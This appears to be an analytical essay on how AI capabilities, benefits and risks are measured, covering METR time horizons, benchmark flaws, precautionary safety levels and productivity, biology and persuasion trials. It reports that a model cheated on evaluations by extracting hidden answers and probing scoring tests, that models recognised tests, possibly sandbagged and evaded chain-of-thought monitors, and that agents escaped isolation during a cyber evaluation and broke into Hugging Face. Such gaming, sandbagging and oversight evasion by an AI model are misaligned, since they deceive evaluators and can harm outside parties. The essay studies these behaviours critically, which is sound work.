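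Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the suite can measure. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. If a system solved all five, and the tasks were independent, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its true success rate was at least 55%. The human completion times are also less reliable for long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the suite in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it counted as long.

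Cheating caused a different problem a month later, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same basic scaffold, and Sol's result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating runs.

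| How METR scores runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. The standard method, which counts cheating runs as failures, is reasonable for an employer who wants the work done as instructed. But it may understate what Sol can do, because Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting the cheating runs as successes overstates its skill at the tasks themselves, although the ability to hack a test might matter to someone worried about hacking. METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

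METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The new test suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These secondhand figures are less reliable than METR's earlier numbers, but they fit the earlier trend.

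The update also included tasks that need judgement, and the systems did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Work such as choosing a research direction is much harder to train for in this way. A test that a computer can score is therefore likely to favour the skills that are easiest to train.

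### Test software and faulty questions

A score depends on both the model and the software around it, which testers call a harness or scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two results for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing which information stays available to the model as it works.

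The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with a rival, because the standard harness is the same for every developer's models. But Astra solved nearly all the puzzles once it had suitable software, so 99.9% is the better measure of what it can do. A regulator that reads only the lower figure might conclude that the model is still well short of solving the test.

Other errors come from flawed test questions. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a system can fix real faults in software, and for a while it was a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 of its 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions, so a system that wrote only correct code could have lost up to 16% of the marks.

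The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. Marking correct answers wrong lowers them, but the two faults don't necessarily cancel out. A model may score well by recalling answers it has seen, while a model that is better at coding loses marks for correct ones. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. By then, developers had been citing it in their announcements for well over a year.

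### Typical performance and best performance

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a system's best performance. It includes choosing the harness, rewording instructions, adding tools, giving the model more computing power and sometimes training it further. METR does some of this on its practice tasks, where it looks for failures unrelated to the model's ability. Afterwards, it checks whether the model's text allowance was large enough.

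A well-run test gives a lower bound on what a system can do, as long as its successes do not come from cheating or from answers it saw in training. A system that fails a task may lack the capability, or the testers may not have found the right way to use it. Outside testers often have only a few weeks, whereas users may have months and may share what they find.

How much this matters depends on what the system is for. Suppose again that a system has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. A hospital that needs 99% reliability could use it only for tasks of about 36 seconds. Someone who can make do with a 5% success rate could use it for tasks of about 60 hours. (METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them.)

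A 5% success rate may be enough for a criminal. If attempts are independent, 50 of them have a 92% chance of producing at least one success, and an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked. It is doubtful that attempts are independent, since GPT-5 failed every time on a third of tasks near its horizon, but attackers can also change their approach between attempts. Misuse depends more on the best performance a determined user can get from a system, while everyday benefit depends on how it performs for ordinary people who ask once and may not notice a mistake.

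Benefits usually depend on a system's typical performance and risks on its best performance, but there are exceptions. A chemist who can screen a thousand suggested molecules and keep one benefits from the system's best performance, while an attacker whose first failure would alert the police depends on its typical performance. Best performance matters more when failures do little harm to the user and successes are easy to recognise. Attacks on software often meet both conditions, but most office work does not, because somebody has to check everything.

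AI systems typically seem to perform much worse at work than test scores suggest. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI to estimate that the systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Task lengths estimated from general test scores were 33 to 41 times as long.

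Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task times on people new to a project, such as freelancers. An expert who knows the code might need only a tenth of the two hours that a newcomer takes. The rest may arise because real work is messier, though the company figures are also less controlled than a test, since staff choose which tasks to hand over. Hong (2026) found something similar in a smaller study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, after trying six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the study. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its general index of AI capability.

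The same test score can overstate an AI system's benefits and understate its potential for misuse. Test tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, so the system looks more useful than it is. Testers also have less time and fewer attempts than attackers, so it looks safer than it is. This gives only limited support to the claim that people can judge benefits more confidently than risks. A company can correct an inflated estimate of benefit within weeks by trying the system on its own work, but a government has no equally safe way to find out how far the best attacker could get.

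### Systems that recognise a test

AI systems can pick up signs that they are being tested, such as an artificial set-up or a task that resembles a known benchmark. METR observed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. A system that recognises a test may behave differently, which affects tests of capability and tests of behaviour in different ways.

A model that recognises a capability test might perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Its successes still set a lower bound on its capability, but the true level could be much higher, and testers cannot count on better prompts to reveal it. In a test of behaviour, the model might act well only because it has recognised the test. A clean record then puts no bound on how often it misbehaves elsewhere, however many trials the testers run, because the rule of three fails when a system can tell trials from later use.

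OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. In biology, OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress, while the outside testers Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks the best explanation for the discrepancy is that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed.

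He may be right, but the evidence is thin. The three groups ran different tests, and OpenAI had also changed when the model refuses high-risk requests, so the scores could easily differ without any sandbagging. This is difficult for a regulator because a model that holds back can get the same score as one that lacks the ability.

METR found Sol's cheating reassuring in one respect. OpenAI had noticed similar incidents in its own use of the model and reported them, which suggests that it would also catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it means that a test that finds no misbehaviour could indicate either a safe model or a deceptive one. METR says outsiders cannot determine which by testing a model before release, and would need deep access to the developer's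 internal systems.

The tests themselves can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation.

### Classifying systems without proof

Developers have to choose safeguards even when their tests leave the main question open. Several have responded with precautionary classification.

Anthropic's policy sets out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could give such help, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. The safeguards made the model's parameters harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related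 requests.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The two main levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are High, for systems that could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical, for systems that could open up new ones. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The direct way to get such evidence is to run a laboratory trial with novices, which is slow and expensive.

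On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber-security. On 1 September it rated Astra its first Critical model in that field. It began releasing the model two days later but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cyber-security and High in biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model the company released after rating it High for AI self-improvement, which concerns how far a system can speed up AI research.

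The strong precautionary principle would have kept all these systems off the market. Precautionary classification is much milder, since a developer can still release the system with extra safeguards. OpenAI has so far released the systems it labelled "Critical".

There is a good case for adding safeguards before tests prove that a system is dangerous. Tests give only a lower bound on what a system can do, so one that scores just below a danger threshold may well exceed it once skilled users have had time with it. Leaving out safeguards that were needed can also cost far more than adding ones that were not. Suppose that extra safeguards cost $100 million a year, that an attack would cost $20 billion, and that the safeguards would stop half of such attacks. The safeguards are then worth having if the yearly chance of an attack is above 1%, and a developer can believe that it is without proof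 of a dangerous capability. A developer can also relax safeguards later if better tests show that they were unnecessary, but it cannot undo an attack.

The practice has drawbacks. Safeguards against hacking also hinder people who defend networks, because they often need the same information as attackers. If developers cannot rule out danger for any new model, every new model will get the same rating, and people will no longer be able to use the rating to decide which models need the most attention. This is likely to happen as existing tests become too easy for new models. Still, these drawbacks are mostly reasons to design the safeguards well and write harder tests.

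The more serious complaint is that the process depends on the developer's own judgement. The company writes the thresholds, chooses most of the tests, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities and interprets the results, and it also earns money from the release. A compute threshold like the EU's is cruder, but it gives outsiders a number to check, which they don't have when a developer says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. A careless developer may call its model safe because it missed grounds for doubt that a careful search would often find. A company might even exaggerate its model's dangerous capabilities, since a warning also advertises the model as powerful.

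A dispute about Anthropic shows how much the judgement matters. The company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years' progress in one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe it had reached that point, and it gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine the claim. METR's best guess was that by October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors). METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to three times and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

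Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This does not prove that Anthropic was wrong in August, because the estimate describes October and its range is wide. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing.

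Independent testers would help, but they would not remove the need for judgement. The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the leaders in cyber-security, while the testing company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Testers also depend on developers for access. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

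## Controlled trials of benefits and harms

An evaluation measures what an AI system can do, but most benefits and many harms depend on what people manage to do with it. Researchers measure this with randomised controlled trials, in which they randomly decide who may use AI, or for which tasks, and compare the results. The difference, called uplift, is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or have easier work than those who don't, and the effects of those differences would otherwise be attributed to AI.

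### Experienced developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial of this kind, which METR ran. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. Each developer listed the tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

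| Source of the figure | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' own forecast | 24% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the typical developer believed afterward that it had taken 80.

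The developers were fairly good at estimating how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI. But they misjudged AI's effect, perhaps because a developer sees code appear in seconds but never sees how the same task would have gone without AI. In screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes losing some of the gains to repeatedly fixing the same simple breaches of coding style. Some developers also found the work less tiring with AI, which is a real benefit but easy to mistake for speed.

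The sample of sixteen people is small, and the interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. A programmer starting a new project, or working on unfamiliar code, might well have gained time. METR (2025) considered the lesson that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the lesson that AI slows developers down. This seems right, since the slowdown may be specific to that setting and those models, but the developers failed to notice it despite having every chance to.

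### The follow-up and its missing developers

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

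METR does not trust these estimates, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. More of them refused to join a study that required them to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from joining. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

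Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save half an hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two, for a total saving of 20 hours in 100, or 20%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks to a trial, the trial measures a saving of 5%. Even with honest reporting and sound random assignment, the result is too low because the tasks on which AI helps most were left out. The same bias arises when the developers who gain most from AI don't take part.

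METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. It thinks AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The direction of the bias is plausible, but the argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives reason to doubt that. Developers who refuse to work without AI value it, but this could be because it makes their work faster or only because it makes their work more pleasant. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, starts from a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and reaches about 20% with assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high speed-ups.

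Developers also struggled to say how long a task had taken when they used an agent, because they often turned to an unrelated task while the agent was working.

Each of the obvious fixes has drawbacks. METR could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but those tasks would be less like real work. It could assign each developer to work always with AI or always without it, which would stop them from holding back individual tasks, but even fewer developers would risk joining and the estimate would be less precise. Short, well-paid trials look more promising, but they will become more expensive as AI improves, because METR has to pay people to do by hand what an agent could finish in a fraction of the time.

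### Clear gains, and larger ones that people feel

Some trials have found clear benefits. Cui and colleagues (2025) ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the gain was concentrated among junior developers, and that senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. METR's first trial recruited almost entirely senior developers of this kind, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

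The 26% figure also has weaknesses. Becker and colleagues point out that in field experiments like this, the number of completed tasks can rise because people split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomly assigning them. The assistants tested are also out of date. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the studies in this literature tested tools that complete code or answer questions, not agents. It also cites a gain of about 15% for customer-support staff, rising to 34% for novices. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) includes a further 14 studies of programmers, but half took place in laboratories and their designs vary widely. It is reasonable to conclude that AI assistants help less experienced workers with well-defined tasks, but it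 is far less certain how much today's agents help experts.

Self-reported gains are much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave lower median answers, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

Time saved can overstate the value of AI because people take on different work when it becomes faster to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten. This counts as nine hours saved, but if nobody would have built the dashboard by hand, the researcher has gained only what the dashboard is worth. In its analysis of coding transcripts, METR (2026) therefore treats the time saved on AI-assisted tasks as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

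Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample was also skewed, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Company productivity figures have the same weakness when they rely on employees' self-reports.

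### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent for harms. It tested whether AI helps beginners acquire the skills for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training, but no instructions for the experiments or guidance on which materials to choose.

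The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show that AI gives novices no help. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters to AI more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial had 153 participants in total, and they already spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory.

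Hong and colleagues also combined all five of the trial's tasks, including pipetting and measuring RNA, in one statistical model, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, although other models they tried gave broadly similar results. Most of the smaller outcomes also favored the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. AI probably gave some help, but the evidence is only suggestive.

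The trial cannot show that the models were safe. The interval extends up to an increase of 2.6 times, which would matter a great deal. An average over novices is also little evidence of what the most able or determined person among thousands could do. The participants could not study at home, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, whereas a persistent attacker would surely try sending one.

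The result doesn't confirm a danger either, since the interval is consistent with no effect and five people succeeded without AI. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, which is used in gene therapy and isn't known to cause disease. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory, the reagents and ready-made DNA fragments, and they split the work into separate tasks, whereas an attacker would have to obtain everything and make the steps fit together. The developers' safety filters were switched off, so the public versions of the same models might have helped less.

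Results on written tests are more alarming. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

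The laboratory participants also judged AI differently from METR's developers. Between the second and the eighth week, those using AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. The AI users may have revised their view because cells die when the advice is bad, whereas a developer who loses 20 minutes to checking code still ends up with working code.

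The trial tested models that were already old when its results were published. It began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five times that of GPT-5. Progress in software does not translate directly into better laboratory advice, but Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do. A trial like theirs takes longer to run and publish than a developer takes to replace the model, which is one reason for precautionary classification.

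### Persuasion, where the user decides what counts as harm

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found a large effect with little statistical doubt, but it is hard to say whether the effect is good or bad. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

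Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching them with the same AI made no significant difference. The gap closed only when the AI had to write messages as short as the debaters' and send them as slowly. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation then fell from about 37 to 12, so its main advantage seems to be the amount of information it can produce. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could rarely tell which claims were false.

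In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

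For Save the Children, the extra 14 or 15 pence is a benefit. Whether donors benefit depends on whether the AI told them the truth, whether they would still approve of the gift later, and whether they gave less to other causes as a result. A fake charity using the same model might raise just as much. The experiment measures the size of the effect, but whether it is a benefit depends on who uses the system and for what purpose.

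Hackenburg and colleagues see the same ambiguity in politics. Cheap persuasion could help a small campaign compete with a rich one, or it could give more influence to whoever can afford the best model or controls what it argues for. They add that the effect on society depends on what AI persuasion replaces. Much political advertising is already misleading, so an accurate chatbot might leave voters better informed.

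How long the effect lasts also matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later. These results are only partly reassuring, because a fraudster needs the victim to stay persuaded only until they pay, while a public-health campaign that wants people to keep taking a medicine needs an effect that lasts for months.

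The laboratory trial is ambiguous in the same way. Hong and colleagues chose their tasks because of the danger of engineered viruses, but a gene-therapy company would benefit from trainees who learned to grow cells six days sooner.

### Why benefits are easier to study

METR could directly test the effect it wanted to measure, because letting programmers use AI was unlikely to do anything worse than waste some of their time. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus or cheat strangers out of their savings, so they have to use safer stand-ins. But making a harmless virus in a well-stocked laboratory may be easier than making a weapon, and people give up a £1 bonus more easily than a month's wages. These studies could therefore overstate or understate the real risk, and researchers cannot measure the error without running the unethical experiment. Ethical concerns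 also limit what researchers publish. Hong and colleagues needed approval from an advisory board that included national-security experts. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld all but 24 of their transcripts, partly because others could use them to train more persuasive models.

Sample size depends more on how long the task takes than on whether a trial concerns benefit or harm. The persuasion experiments were large because a conversation takes only 15 minutes, while the biology trial's tasks take weeks, which kept it small.

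All these trials miss some of the people who matter most. METR lost its keenest AI users, though it could interview some of them about the tasks they were withholding. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, and paid students are a poor substitute for someone with a motive and months to spare. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had signed up for studies, and people who would never agree to such a conversation might respond differently. It is also becoming harder to keep control groups from using AI. Hong and colleagues had to block it on their participants' devices and network, and four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using it occasionally.

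Trials of benefit and harm go out of date equally fast, but relying on an old trial of harm can have worse consequences. A government may leave a dangerous model without safeguards because an old trial found no significant uplift, whereas a company that relies on an old trial of benefit may miss a productivity gain that it can still make the next year.

The trials give little evidence that people judge AI's benefits better than its risks. Experts overestimated AI's effect in both cases. Economists and machine-learning researchers expected it to save developers more than a third of their time, but developers took longer with it. Before the biology trial, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The developers' mistake is, if anything, more worrying, because they were judging their own work after weeks of practice with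 the tools.

Employers can correct such mistakes about benefits by safely running a new trial whenever the model changes. This justifies confidence in particular findings, such as the gains among junior developers, but not in benefits that nobody has tried to measure. A government can and should repeat the laboratory trial of harm with newer models and more people, but the volunteers will still be making a harmless virus.

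## Records of AI systems in use

Once an AI system is in everyday use, companies can record what people do with it without recruiting volunteers. These records cover staff who would never join a trial, and sometimes harms that no researcher could ethically cause. But AI use was not randomly assigned, so an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without AI. The records also miss many harms.

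### From code written to software used

A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number they merged each month, and gave them a year to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

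This before-and-after figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To adjust for this, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while those coworkers go from 20 to 22. Her output grew by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36. He and colleagues' preferred estimate of AI's effect by April 2026 is a factor of 1.46.

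Even that estimate is shaky, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Most of the estimated gain comes from a link between output and accumulated use, which could partly arise because people who ship more code also use the tools more. Averaged over all the months of AI use, the effect is 42% in the simplest model but 14% in one that compares adopters only with people who had not yet started. He and colleagues think the 14% is too low because that model treats a steep company-wide rise in early 2026 as unrelated to AI. The company was also keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies would probably see smaller gains.

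There is little sign that engineers split one change into two, although the public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and output barely changed when the company announced the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output.

He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code was worth. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring, but they reverse a change only after someone notices a fault. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares reviews across 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared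 after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific accounts caused it.

A merged change still has to reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates how much of the extra activity remains at later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

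| What the developers produced | Multiple of the amount expected without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They avoided comparisons with current non-adopters because some of those may have been using AI privately. They also checked that adopters and their matches had been following similar trends, and tested the method on coding tools without AI. These checks make it unlikely that the whole effect is spurious, but they can't fully rule out that some developers took up an AI agent because they were about to start a big project,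 and would have produced more anyway.

The explanation Demirer and colleagues favour for the shrinking gains is that people still have to review code and decide what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25, a low value. In a simplified version with one stage, where code and human work have equal weight and both start at 1, this gives:

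output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code then raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26% unless people do more work too.

App stores have more new apps than before, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps in the first three months after release, in any of the four marketplaces they examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. This comparison is weaker than the one between developers because it only follows totals over time and has no group without AI. It also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, such as a hospital's booking program, and can miss updates that help an existing app's users without attracting new ones. The result is a good reason to doubt that 180% more activity means 180% more benefit, but it doesn't show that the benefit is zero.

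A different method applied to GitHub data gives a far smaller estimate of AI's effect on activity. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in the journal Science, used a program that recognises AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US and had raised online code contributions by 3.6%. The two studies cover different tools and identify AI use differently, so neither refutes the other. But their estimates differ fiftyfold, so quoting either without its method could mislead.

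Most companies use AI to increase profit, and the evidence that it does so is even thinner. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on their organisation's operating profit was roughly flat, at 37% compared with 39% in the previous edition (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). The new survey drew 1,719 online responses, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Two random samples of that size could easily differ by three points by chance, so the two-point fall does not show a real decline.

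The survey cannot show how much profit comes from AI, because it has no comparison group and relies on what respondents believe. The developers in METR's study misjudged AI's effect on their own work, and its effect on a whole company's profit is harder for a manager to isolate. The percentage of companies reporting gains can also stay flat while the gains grow, since a company that earns ten times as much from AI as last year still counts as one company. Confident claims about AI's benefits therefore usually rest on counts of activity, which are the easiest figures to collect but the least informative about the results people want.

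### How two break-ins came to light

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The agents were working on 898 hacking exercises that OpenAI used to measure their abilities, with some of the usual safeguards removed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and at least some of those were unintentionally impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found ways to reach one another and the internet, and shared what they learned on an improvised message board.

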